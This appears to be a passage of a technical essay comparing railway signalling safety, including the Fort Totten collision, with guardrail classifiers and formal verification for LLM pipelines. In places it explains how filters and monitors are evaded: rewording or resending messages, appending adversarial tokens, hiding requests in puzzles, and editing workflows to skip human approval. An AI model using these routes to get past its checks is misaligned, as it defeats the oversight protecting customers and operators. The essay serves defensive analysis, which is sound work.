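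Because the current flows when there is no train, a blown fuse, a loose connection, a stolen cable or a broken rail cuts it off and the relay drops, just as it would for a train. The track then reads "occupied", the signals stay red, and trains run late. Network Rail's *Track circuits explained* (2019) describes the device as one that detects the *absence* of a train, since a "clear" reading normally requires both a working circuit and an empty track. US federal rules, in eCFR's *Part 236*, require railroads to design their safety-related control circuits on this "closed circuit principle".

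A wrong-side failure is a signalling failure that leaves the railway in an unsafe condition, such as a track circuit that reads "clear" with a train on it. Track circuits can fail this way, although Rail Engineer maintains that any failure of one gives the same reading as a train. Network Rail's *Wrong-side failure of track circuits due to rust on the rail head* (2013) warned signallers about several incidents on track that had just come into use. Rust had insulated the rails from the wheels, so the circuits failed to detect trains until the rust wore off.

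The US rules also allow for this. A railroad does not break them if rust, sand or dirt keeps a circuit from detecting a train, but it must take precautions wherever it knows of the problem. Wrong-side failures are not especially rare. *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (Short, 2019) cites an average of just under 500 a year in the European Union between 2011 and 2015, across all kinds of signalling equipment.

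### The collision near Fort Totten

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the operator of the moving train. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) attributes the accident mainly to a track circuit that failed to detect the stationary train and to the transit authority's failure to use a test that would have found the fault.

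Metro's track circuits used a coded signal instead of a steady current, but they also reported a section clear if the signal reached the receiver. In the faulty circuit, the transmitter also produced an unwanted oscillation, which leaked to the receiver through the metal equipment racks without passing through the rails. The oscillation resembled the proper signal closely enough to hold the relay up, so the section read as clear even when a train was on it.

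Five days before the accident, technicians had replaced a component of this circuit and raised the transmitter's power to make the circuit work. From then on, the circuit detected almost no trains. Nobody noticed, because each train's momentum carried it into the next section, where detection worked normally.

Train 214 was different because it was moving slowly behind another train. Metro's control system sent speed commands only to sections that read as occupied, so train 214 received none. Trains stop as a fail-safe when they receive no command, and this one came to rest entirely inside the faulty section.

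The system had meanwhile stopped the following train, number 112. Once train 214 had disappeared from the readings, the track ahead of train 112 appeared clear, and the system authorised it to accelerate to 55 miles per hour. Its operator couldn't see around the curve and applied the emergency brake too late. The trains collided about 48 seconds after the authorisation. When investigators examined the relay afterwards, it still indicated that the section was clear, although both trains were standing there.

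The control logic had responded correctly to the readings it received. If an engineer had proved that the system never sends a train at speed into a section that reads as occupied, that theorem would have been true throughout the accident.

Better logic might still have helped. NTSB notes that the system calculated speeds from current readings alone. A train can't vanish from the middle of a line, so logic that also used earlier readings could have treated the disappearance as a fault. A separate computer in the control centre did check for such patterns, but it raised about 3,000 alarms a week for circuits that seemed to have missed a train, and the alarms cleared automatically. NTSB recommended a system that would detect missed trains immediately and alert staff.

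A pipeline can use the same idea to a limited extent, for example by refusing to reply when two checks disagree. But if both checks allow an unacceptable reply, the control logic has no disagreement to detect.

The accident also shows that leaving the inputs to a separate safety analysis helps only if that analysis is good. In 1980, a consulting firm had studied how Metro trains might collide, but it did not consider failures in the track circuits.

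### How a classifier differs from a track circuit

Failing closed is like one part of the track circuit's design, in which a dead circuit counts as an occupied track. But it does not protect against a wrong *allow*, because the pipeline cannot distinguish it from a correct one.

The physics of a track circuit makes most faults read as "occupied", but a classifier's mistakes have no comparable tendency towards "block". It may err either way on an unfamiliar message. Even at a stricter setting, some unacceptable messages will get through.

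People can also provoke a classifier's mistakes on purpose, whereas rust causes collisions only by accident. An attacker can reword a message until the check allows it and then reuse the wording. Sometimes resending the same message may be enough, because a classifier's score for the same text can vary, as it apparently did in Jinno's test.

Railways also have agreed figures for how often a dangerous failure may happen, known as tolerable hazard rates. In European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015), the target depends on the worst accident that the failure could credibly cause by itself:

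| Possible accident | Target, per operating hour | Equivalent in continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| many people affected, several deaths | at most 10⁻⁹ | once in about 114,000 years |
| very few people affected, at least one death | at most 10⁻⁷ | once in about 1,140 years |

A supplier that demonstrates the relevant rate, and meets some further conditions, does not have to reduce the risk any more.

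Showing that real equipment meets such targets is hard. Short tried to do so for systems built to safety integrity level 4, the strictest level in the European signalling standards, which corresponds to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. The systems Short could find data for had run for about 710 million hours without causing an accident. Cautiously assuming one accident gives a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

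But most dangerous failures don't end in an accident. In Britain, about one in 500 potentially dangerous cases of a train passing a red signal led to an accident. If the ratio is similar for signalling failures, the rate of dangerous failures could be between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per hour, well above the target. Short thinks the true figure is probably lower, because the data covered only some of the equipment in use. So even the railways can't yet confirm from experience that they meet their target.

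Developers publish the accuracy of guard classifiers on benchmarks, but there appears to be no agreed standard for what is good enough in a given application, such as a refund assistant.

Borrowing the railway's numbers wouldn't solve this, because under the European standards the calculated rate covers only random failures, such as a component wearing out. The Commission's regulation defines a systematic failure as one that recurs "under some particular combination of inputs", and a message that reliably gets past a classifier fits this definition well. Railway suppliers are supposed to control systematic failures through careful specification, design and review. That is difficult with a learned model, because nobody specifies or reviews its individual decisions.

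### Which properties survive a wrong verdict

The shop can't make its classifiers perfect, but it can choose properties that depend less on them. One way to sort the properties is to imagine that every check allows everything, and ask which of the proved properties would still be useful. They would all still be true, because the model checker proved them with the verdicts unconstrained, which includes this case.

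"No refund runs unless the input check has allowed the message" remains true, but it no longer prevents anything. A cap on the amount is different. Suppose the shop changes the Refund rule so that it applies only to refunds of at most $500. The model needs one more variable, *within_cap*, which the language model can set to *yes* or *no* when it requests a refund. The property is:

> G (refunded ⇒ within_cap)

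This limits the loss from each refund even if the checks are useless. The shop's other wishes can be sorted in the same way:

| What the shop wants | If every check allows everything | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds $500 | still holds | the payment system pays the amount in the call |
| No order gets two refunds | still holds | the record of earlier refunds is complete |
| No refund above $100 runs without a supervisor's approval | still holds | the approval is genuine |
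| Every run ends in a reply or a refusal | still holds | the timers work |
| No refund goes to a customer who is lying | fails | the fraud check is right |
| No reply insults a customer | fails | the output check is right |
| No reply reveals another customer's address | fails | the output check is right |

The properties that still hold need suitable rules in the control logic, and their proofs have assumptions too. But these are assumptions about ordinary software and records, which the shop can test and audit. (The supervisor may also approve a refund by mistake, which the proof can't rule out.)

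The shop can sometimes move a property from the lower part of the table to the upper part by changing the design. If the assistant's lookup tool returns only the logged-in customer's records, the language model never receives anyone else's address from the shop's database, so it can't pass one on. Preventing such leaks then depends much less on the output check. The new property concerns which records the tool may return, and a model checker can check that.

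There is no such redesign for insults or false statements, because the harm is in the words themselves.

A property can hold whatever verdicts the classifiers return and still allow harm. With a cap of $500 and one refund per order, a dishonest customer with ten orders could get $5,000. The shop could add a daily limit, but every limit like this will also inconvenience some honest customers. The shop still needs the classifiers to tell honest and dishonest customers apart within those limits.

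### "Verified" and "safe"

The objection that these guarantees miss most of what people worry about is largely right for a chatbot that only produces text. Even for agents that use tools, much of the harm can be in the text, as it was in the attacks that succeeded despite *LEANGUARD*.

The faults in the control logic are real, and better classifiers would not fix them. Some may be deliberate. Xavier and colleagues consider an attacker who can edit a workflow's files and adds a branch that bypasses human approval. A structural check before each release could catch this without judging any text, although they have not tested it against a determined attacker. Because the control logic is so small, such checks take little effort and are worth doing for any pipeline that can spend money or delete data.

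The more serious worry is that people will read "verified" as "safe". Moon and Varshney's subtitle promises "AI Safety Guarantees Independent of Alignment", but readers learn only later in the paper that deception is out of scope. A customer who sees only the word "verified" on a product page will probably never learn what the proof excludes.

Developers may also become less careful. The NTSB cites research showing that people often fail to notice when a normally reliable automatic system goes wrong, and it thought the operator of train 112 had probably come to trust hers. It is unknown whether a proof has this effect on guardrail teams, but a team could easily review fewer conversations because its pipeline is "verified".

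The European railway regulation offers a partial remedy. It requires suppliers to record the conditions under which a system is safe to use, and to pass them on to whoever must show that the system is safe as part of the railway. A guardrail developer could similarly state the exact property proved instead of just calling the pipeline "verified". For the refund assistant, the property would be that no reply goes out unless the output classifier has allowed it. The developer would also publish the classifier's measured miss rate, the kinds of message used to measure it, and the name of the person responsible for keeping that rate up to date.

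## Can the classifiers themselves be verified?

A proof about the control logic leaves open whether the classifier's verdicts are right. Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, mostly of networks that classify images. The usual property is robustness, which means that no small change to the input changes the label. For an input x and a small distance ε:

> ∀x′: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ label(x′) = label(x)

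This requirement makes sense for a photo of a stop sign, because every slightly altered version still shows a stop sign, but it fits text badly.

### Small changes to a sentence

Text is discrete, so there is nothing halfway between "refund" and "refuse". Researchers therefore work with embeddings, which are vectors that a language model computes from sentences, and prove that the classifier gives the same label to every vector in a small region. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, point out that very few of the vectors in such a region usually correspond to actual sentences. Shrinking the region makes the proof easier but leaves even fewer sentences in it. They found that regions drawn around a sentence and several variations of it were easier to verify and contained more sentences. But the networks they verified had only about 10,000 parameters, while NVIDIA's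 content safety classifier has four billion.

Closeness is also a poor measure of shared meaning. One extra word turns "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee", and Casadio and colleagues left such edits out of their medical data because the right label might change. Even rewording can change the meaning. When they had a language model rephrase a question about whether the chatbot was human, one result was a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation. If a verified region contained both the original question and this rewording, the proof would guarantee the wrong label for one of them.

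Finally, nobody has a formal definition of "harmful". A railway engineer can write down that points must not move while the track over them is occupied, but people who build classifiers to detect insults usually rely on a large set of labelled examples instead of a definition.

### Erasing words and checking again

One kind of certificate applies to real text. Attackers can sometimes get a harmful request past a filter by adding nonsense to the end. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) counter this in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* with a procedure called erase-and-check. It runs the filter on the whole message, erases the last token (a word or part of one), runs the filter again, and continues until it has erased *d* tokens. If the filter flags any version, the procedure blocks the message.

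Suppose the filter recognises a certain harmful request and an attacker adds 15 tokens to it. With *d* = 20, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request, so the procedure blocks the message whatever the 15 tokens were. The proof assumes only that the filter gives the same answer to the same text, so it is a proof about the control logic and holds for any such classifier.

The certificate is limited by the filter's measured accuracy on unaltered harmful requests. On one benchmark, this was 92 percent for Llama 2 and 100 percent for a smaller model that the team had fine-tuned on requests from the same collection. The guarantee also does not cover attacks that reword the request. Even covering added tokens takes a lot of computation if they can go anywhere. For a 100-token message with up to three additions, the filter would have to check 166,751 versions.

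### Boxes around harmful examples

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, look inside the classifier instead. Their classifiers have two parts. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, turns the message into a vector x. A much simpler final layer turns the vector into a score between 0 and 1:

> score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The sigmoid function σ always rises as the sum in the brackets rises. The classifier flags the message as harmful if the score is above a threshold τ.

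The method has three steps:

1. Run known harmful messages through the transformer and collect their vectors.
2. Draw a box around the vectors, from the lowest to the highest value in each dimension.
3. Find the lowest score anywhere in the box. If it is above τ, the classifier flags every point in the box.

The third step is easy because the lowest sum gives the lowest score, and each term can be minimised separately. A term is smallest at the lowest value in its dimension if the weight is positive, and at the highest value if the weight is negative. This gives the exact lowest score, and the computation time grows linearly with the number of dimensions.

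For example, a classifier might have two dimensions with weights 2 and −1, with *b* = 0 and τ = 0.5. Two harmful messages have the vectors (1, 0) and (3, 4). Both sums are 2 and both scores are 0.88, so the classifier catches both. But the box around them has a corner at (1, 4), where the sum is −2 and the score is 0.12, so the box fails.

A box tilted to lie along the line between the two messages would pass. Kezins and colleagues rotate their boxes to fit the data more tightly, but rotation can't remove every empty corner. The vectors of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so a box around them has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ corners, and 10,000 examples can be near only a tiny fraction of those.

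The team's other method replaces the box with one or more Gaussian clusters, which are bell-shaped clouds fitted to the vectors. The weighted sum then follows a bell curve too, with some mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The share of a cluster that the classifier flags is:

> 1 − Φ((ln(τ/(1−τ)) − m) / s)

Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. Averaging over the clusters, weighted by their size, gives the "certified coverage".

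### The results for three classifiers

The team trained classifiers based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built the regions from 10,000 toxic examples. Every arrangement of boxes failed, which means that it contained a point the classifier would label as safe. (Where the team used several boxes for one classifier, it gives a single result for the whole set, so some of those boxes may have passed.)

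The team used two thresholds. The optimal one balances the two kinds of error, and the pessimistic one is low enough to catch all 100 harmful messages in a small test set, which also contained 100 harmless ones:

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified coverage, optimal threshold | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Certified coverage, pessimistic threshold | 100% | 98% | 80% |
| Harmful messages caught, optimal threshold | 86 | 85 | 100 |
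| Harmless messages flagged, optimal threshold | 6 | 25 | 3 |
| Harmless messages flagged, pessimistic threshold | 59 | 83 | 3 |

Certified coverage is a poor guide to how the classifiers did on the test. GPT-2 has the highest coverage at the optimal threshold, but it missed 15 harmful messages while Llama missed none. One reason is that coverage measures a share of the fitted cloud, not of real messages. BERT, for example, has 100 percent coverage with a pessimistic threshold of 0.13, but it misses one of the toxic examples used to fit the cloud, which scored only 0.07.

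### Do the points correspond to real text?

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in models like GPT-2 and Llama, different prompts almost certainly give different final vectors. A vector that came from a prompt therefore identifies that prompt in principle, although their recovery algorithm needs the vectors from every position in the text, not just the last. Kezins and colleagues' claim that it is fundamentally impossible to turn a point in a box back into a message is too strong for these models.

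The bigger problem is that most points in a box do not come from any prompt, because a box contains infinitely many points and a model with a limited input length can accept only finitely many messages. The worst corner of a box very probably corresponds to no text, so a failed box is not in itself evidence that anyone could get a harmful message past the classifier.

Running the classifiers directly on the toxic examples gave better evidence than the geometric analysis. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, far below their optimal thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80, so each classifier missed at least one toxic example. A single box drawn around all 10,000 examples must fail verification if the classifier misses even one of them. GPT-2's box also enclosed many harmless test messages, so some of the low scores inside it may be correct.

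If a box did pass, the classifier would be certain to flag every message whose vector landed inside it, including messages nobody had tested. But the proof covers only the final layer. The transformer determines where a message lands, and an attacker would look for a wording that lands outside the box. Ordinary toxic messages often land outside too. Llama's single box contained only 23 percent of the toxic messages held back for testing.

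### Why some policies have no perfect guard

For some policies, no method could produce a perfect classifier. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove this with three definitions:

- A generator is a program that produces text from a prompt and some random choices. The theorem assumes that it can produce every finite string.
- A policy is a fixed set of forbidden strings.
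- A guard is any program that reads a prompt and an output and always finishes with a decision to block or pass. It may itself be a language model.

A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, and exact if it also passes every permitted one. The theorem is that an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given string is forbidden. If the policy is undecidable, every guard misclassifies infinitely many strings.

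The first part holds because any such algorithm can serve as the guard, and any exact guard can be used to build such an algorithm. Given a string, the algorithm searches for a prompt that can produce it, then runs the guard on the prompt and string together. The search always succeeds because the generator can produce every string.

A guard for an undecidable policy must be wrong about infinitely many strings. If it were wrong about only 50, a programmer could add a table with the right answers for those 50 and make the guard exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. The same argument works for any finite number of errors.

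A sound guard never passes a forbidden string, so it must block any string it can't classify. All of its infinitely many errors are therefore permitted strings that it blocks.

A policy that forbids any program that ever deletes the order database is undecidable. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates why with a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is harmless exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. A sound guard must block the program unless it can prove the conjecture, and no algorithm can settle every question of this kind.

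### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem assumes outputs of unlimited length. If length is limited, the forbidden outputs form a finite set, and a table of them would be an exact guard, although the table could be too large to store. Exact guards also exist for banned phrases and for programs that are certain to stop within a known number of steps.

Judging a program's actions is easier than judging its text. A monitor that checks each action before it happens can block an attempt to delete the database without having to predict whether the program will ever make one. This favours checks at the tool call, like the refund assistant's $500 cap.

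The theorem also doesn't set a minimum error rate. If a finite set of strings makes up 99.9 percent of a model's actual output, a guard that passes the permitted strings in this set and blocks everything else is sound, and it blocks a permitted output less than 0.1 percent of the time. To build this guard, however, someone has to know which strings in the set are permitted. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the hard cases are typical of adversaries, not of ordinary programs.

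The theorem doesn't affect proofs about finite control logic, because its argument relies on infinitely many strings and the refund assistant has only 22 reachable states. Amer and colleagues list finite-state model checking among the methods that can still give specific guarantees.

It is also unclear whether the theorem applies to a policy such as "no insults", which doesn't define a set of strings. The closest result in the work concerns messages that lead a reader to do harm, but it assumes an idealised reader who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory.

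### Stronger claims

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) uses a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that some prompts will evade any set of guardrails. The US standards agency NIST, where Vassilev works, repeats this conclusion on its website. The conclusion can't be right as stated, because a filter that blocks every prompt lets nothing through. The proof shows that a statement about the length of the programs that can output a given prompt is unprovable, but that statement isn't about whether a filter would pass the prompt. The practical advice, to keep looking for new attacks and updating the rules, is still sensible.

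A result about computing time is more relevant to real pipelines, because their classifiers are usually much smaller than the models they guard. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker could hide a harmful request in a puzzle that takes a long time to solve. The main model has time to solve it, but a much faster filter can't distinguish the message from a harmless one. The proof relies on standard assumptions from cryptography and a language model built for the purpose. It therefore shows that efficient filters need not exist for every model, but it doesn't show that they fail for the models in use.

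### Deployed classifiers

None of these results matters much yet for the classifiers that companies use. NVIDIA's classifier misclassifies about one in seven benchmark prompts. The undecidability theorem doesn't explain errors that common, and better training may well reduce them. The box method needs little enough computation to run on any classifier with a suitable final layer, but so far it has revealed less than running the classifiers on the same 10,000 examples.

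The theorem is more useful for judging suppliers' claims. If a supplier claims that its guard blocks every harmful program and passes every harmless one, without restricting which programs it covers, the claim is false however good the guard is. Amer and colleagues recommend writing such requirements as a tolerated error rate for a specified pattern of use and adversary.

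## Can classifier error rates be put into the model?

A team that can't verify its classifier can still measure the classifier's error rates. But a miss rate of 10 percent isn't enough to determine how many unacceptable replies reach customers, because the control logic may run several checks or request another draft after a block. Probabilistic model checking combines the measured rates with the control logic to compute the overall probability that an unacceptable reply reaches a customer.

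With unconstrained verdicts, a checker asks only whether a bad state is reachable. In a probabilistic model each step also has a probability, and the steps that leave a state add up to 1. The model is a Markov chain if these probabilities depend only on the current state. PRISM and Storm are the usual tools, and a typical query in PRISM looks like this:

> P=? [ F leaked ]

This formula gives the probability that the pipeline ever delivers an unacceptable reply. F means "now or later", as before, and P comes from PCTL, a probabilistic version of CTL. The tool calculates the probability from the chain, whereas the statistical model checking of Belgian stations estimated probabilities from random simulations.

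### A loop that asks for another draft

Suppose the refund assistant's output check misses 10 percent of unacceptable drafts, and a customer sends a message to which the language model only ever writes unacceptable drafts. If the pipeline refuses after the first block, the customer receives an unacceptable reply 10 percent of the time. Now a developer who wants fewer refusals makes the pipeline request a new draft after each block, up to three drafts in all. In PRISM's language, the new design is:

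```
dtmc
module output_check
  n     : [1..3] init 1;   // number of the draft
  reply : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 held, 1 delivered, 2 refused
  [] reply=0 & n<3 -> 0.1:(reply'=1) + 0.9:(n'=n+1);
  [] reply=0 & n=3 -> 0.1:(reply'=1) + 0.9:(reply'=2);
  [] reply>0 -> true;
endmodule
```

The first rule covers the first two drafts. With probability 0.1 the check misses and the pipeline sends the reply, and with probability 0.9 it moves on to the next draft. After a third block, the pipeline refuses. The last rule keeps a finished run in its final state.

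The answer to P=? [ F reply=1 ] is easiest to find by working backwards:

- From the third draft, the probability of a leak is 0.1.
- From the second, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.
- From the first, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271.

The probability of a leak has risen from 10 to 27.1 percent, although the classifier is the same. With no limit on the number of drafts, a leak would eventually be certain. Ordinary model checking would report no violation, because every delivered reply still has an *allow*.

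The loop can still be a good idea for other messages. Suppose only 2 percent of drafts are unacceptable, and the check also wrongly blocks 6 percent of the acceptable ones. Without the loop, 0.20 percent of customers receive an unacceptable reply and 7.7 percent receive a refusal. With three independent drafts, unacceptable replies rise only to 0.22 percent, and refusals fall to about 0.05 percent. The shop should therefore run the query for both kinds of message before deciding whether to use the loop.

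### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

The 0.1 in these rules has to come from testing the classifier. A confusion matrix counts, for each true label, how often the classifier returned each possible label. A single accuracy figure, such as the 85 or 86 percent that NVIDIA reports for its classifier on prompts, isn't enough because it doesn't separate misses from wrong blocks.

The method comes from research on self-driving cars. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, gave an algorithm that turns a confusion matrix and a controller into a Markov chain. Their example is a car that must stop if a pedestrian is on the sidewalk and must not stop otherwise. The algorithm builds a separate chain for each true situation, so the refund assistant would need one chain for acceptable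 drafts and another for unacceptable ones. Badithela and her co-authors also found that tuning a classifier to miss as little as possible isn't always the best way to meet the whole system's requirements.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the same idea to TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A simple controller then goes straight or turns. The team grouped the estimates into five positions and three headings and ran the network on 11,108 labelled images. These are the results for the heading:

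| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight (7,035 images) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| left (2,101 images) | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| right (1,972 images) | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

Each percentage becomes a transition probability. When the aircraft is pointing straight ahead, for example, the model moves to "estimated straight" with probability 4,748 / 7,035, or 0.675. The model doesn't include pixels or the network's weights, so its size would be the same for any network with the same outputs, however large. The team added the controller's rules and a simple description of how the aircraft moves, then used PRISM to compute the probability that it leaves the taxiway or turns too far. A query covering 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

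The team also modelled a guard that checks for signs inside the network that an estimate is likely to be wrong. When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after a fixed number of rejections in a row. The guard accepted 82.1 percent of the images. The network estimated the heading correctly on 76 percent of the accepted images, compared with 70 percent of all images, and the computed probability of an error fell.

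TaxiNet's guard loop resembles the refund assistant's loop for requesting new drafts, but has the opposite effect. The guard repeats until it has an image that the network is probably accurate on. If every draft is unacceptable, the refund assistant repeats until the check wrongly passes one or no drafts are left.

Both calculations assume that repetitions are independent. If the TaxiNet system may try three images, the model gives a probability of 0.179³, or 0.6 percent, that the guard rejects all three. But low sun that spoils one image will probably spoil the next, so the true figure is likely to be higher. Three drafts written in reply to the same message are also likely to resemble each other. If the check always gave all three the same verdict, the loop would leak 10 percent instead of 27.1 percent.

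### Modelling the language model itself

A few researchers have applied these checkers to language models directly. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) treats the text written so far as a state and the choice of the next token as a step. A language model already assigns a probability to every possible next token, so nobody has to estimate these probabilities from a test. There are too many possible tokens to follow them all, so the paper's tool keeps only the most likely ones at each step and assigns the remaining probability to a single "everything else" state, where the analysis stops.

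In one test, the team gave two of Google's Gemma models the opening words of *Lolita* and calculated how likely the next five tokens were to match the novel closely. The probability was 33 percent for the larger model and 6 percent for the smaller one. These are lower limits because the tool kept at most five tokens at each step and stopped adding them once they covered 90 percent of the probability. Over five steps, about 40 percent of the probability could end up in the "everything else" state, or more if five tokens covered less than 90 percent. Checking even five tokens can take hours. A similar query about the Mistral 7B model, with more tokens allowed at each step, produced 255,085 states and took about seven hours to build and check, after more than six hours of preparation.

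In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), the same team instead had a language model choose the moves in a small game, such as driving a taxi without running out of fuel. The tool queries the language model for a move in each state the game can reach and passes the resulting chain to Storm. This works only if the language model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, which the team ensured by fixing the random seed. The choice must also depend only on the current state, which is not true of a customer service conversation unless the state includes the whole conversation.

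The chain can also come from observing an agent. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that groups an agent's situations into a small number of states and counts how often one state follows another in recorded runs. In its household agent example, the stove went from off to on in 31 of 184 recorded steps from one state, so that transition gets a probability of 16.85 percent. At run time, the monitor computes the probability that the agent will stay safe and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold. Prompting the agent again at that point cut unsafe behaviour by 65 percent, and the agent still completed 80 percent as many tasks as before. In their review, Dantas and colleagues found no other work on probabilistic safety, and none that used a tool like PRISM to check a language model agent's plans.

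### Two checks that make the same mistakes

Suppose the refund assistant has two output checks, with miss rates of 5 and 10 percent, and delivers a reply only if both allow it. If their errors are independent, they both miss 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 percent, of unacceptable drafts. But if the second check misses everything that the first one misses, the pair lets through 5 percent, the same as the first check alone. The individual miss rates are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to determine the miss rate of the pair.

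People often assume independence anyway. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a short program that multiplies the miss rates of up to five layers of protection. It warns that the assumption fails when layers come from the same family of models, because one input can get past all of them.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the effect on 1,119 proposed agent actions, of which the checks should have blocked 560. The checks were a set of 174 fixed text patterns and several language models acting as judges:

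| Pair of checks | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| two language model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |
| fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |

Multiplying was about right for the rules and a judge but understated the two judges' joint misses almost fivefold. Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that a stack is worth:

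> n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. The two judges together count as 1.3 layers, and the rules with one judge count as 2.1. Values slightly above 2 can occur by chance or because the checks tend to miss different things.

A Markov chain can represent this dependence if the second check's miss rate depends on the first check's verdict. In Yang's data, one judge missed about half of the actions that the other had missed, so the probability of a second miss after a first should be about 0.5, not 0.105. A team has to run both checks on the same examples to find this number, because two suppliers' separate test reports don't contain it.

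Two classifiers can make the same mistakes without having anything in common internally. Suppose 90 percent of a shop's unacceptable drafts are in English, where each of two checks misses 5 percent, and the rest are in a language where each misses 55 percent. Each check then misses 10 percent overall. Even if their errors are independent within each language, together they miss 3.25 percent of drafts, rather than the 1 percent expected from multiplying their overall miss rates, because both do worse in the second language. Yang estimated that 32 to 62 percent of the judges' agreement came from some actions being harder to judge, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and what counted as a miss.

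Improving one check doesn't necessarily improve the pipeline. When Yang added rules about cloud services, the rules alone missed 20 percent fewer actions. But when combined with any three of the judges, they let through the same actions as before, because those judges already caught everything useful that the new rules caught.

The control logic can also affect what counts as a miss. Some of Yang's checks could return "review", which refers the action to a person, and one judge did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. The rates in the table above count a review as a catch, which is correct if the pipeline waits for the person. If the pipeline treats "review" as permission to continue, each review of a dangerous action is a miss. Yang counted reviews as misses when calculating the 20 percent improvement. Switching between the two definitions reversed five of Yang's conclusions.

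### Many attempts

A small miss rate applies to each attempt, and there may be many of them. If two independent checks together miss 0.5 percent of unacceptable messages and the pipeline receives 100 such messages, the chance that at least one gets through is:

> 1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

The 39 percent figure assumes that the attempts are independent. If all 100 messages were identical and the checks always gave the same text the same verdict, the chance would still be 0.5 percent. However the attempts depend on each other, the chance can't exceed 100 × 0.5 percent, or 50 percent. The expected number of messages that get through is 0.5 in every case, so estimating the expected number of leaks doesn't require the independence assumption, though calculating the chance of having none does.

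### Inputs that differ from the test

All these calculations assume that the messages a classifier receives in use resemble those in its test. Păsăreanu and her co-authors state this assumption for images, requiring that the kinds of image not change over time and that the test images be a representative sample.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, showed how much depends on it. They divided TaxiNet's images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 percent of the bright images but only 53.87 percent of the dark ones. The team then built a Markov chain for each condition and one for all the images together, and computed the probability of an error over 40 steps for an aircraft that starts more or less in the right position:

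| Lighting | Probability of an error, at worst |
|---|---|
| bright throughout | 3.0% |
| dark throughout | 55.1% |
| both kinds mixed at random | 30.7% |

The average error rate is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for the dark, so it doesn't fit the conditions in which the aircraft taxis. An error rate averaged over the shop's customers has the same problem, because their language varies too.

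Separate chains can also be used to bound the probability of error when conditions change in an unknown order. If the probability of an error is at most ε in any one stretch of taxiway, bright or dark, then the probability of an error over *k* stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. Watson and colleagues prove this under the condition that each stretch leaves the aircraft in a state from which the limit ε applies again.

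Guardrail checks can be just as sensitive. Yang's rules missed 6.1 percent of the dangerous actions in one collection, where a new rule had been added whenever an example exposed a gap. They missed 52.9 percent in another collection, which covered subjects the rules did not target, such as cloud credentials and databases, but was not designed to evade them.

Like the messages, the classifier can change. For one judge, Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but the provider used Claude Opus 4.8 for 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of these, the only sign of the switch was a field that recorded which model had answered. A team that uses a provider's classifier should record that field and measure the error rates again when the version changes.

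### Intervals and worst cases

Some of these problems can be fixed within the model. The simplest to fix is the uncertainty from small tests. If a check misses 10 of 100 unacceptable drafts, its true miss rate could reasonably be anywhere from 4.9 to 17.6 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). The engineer can put this range into the model instead of 0.1 and have the model checker find the lowest and highest answers. For the loop with three drafts, the leak is then between 14 and 44 percent. With 100 misses in 1,000 drafts, the range narrows to between 23 and 32 percent.

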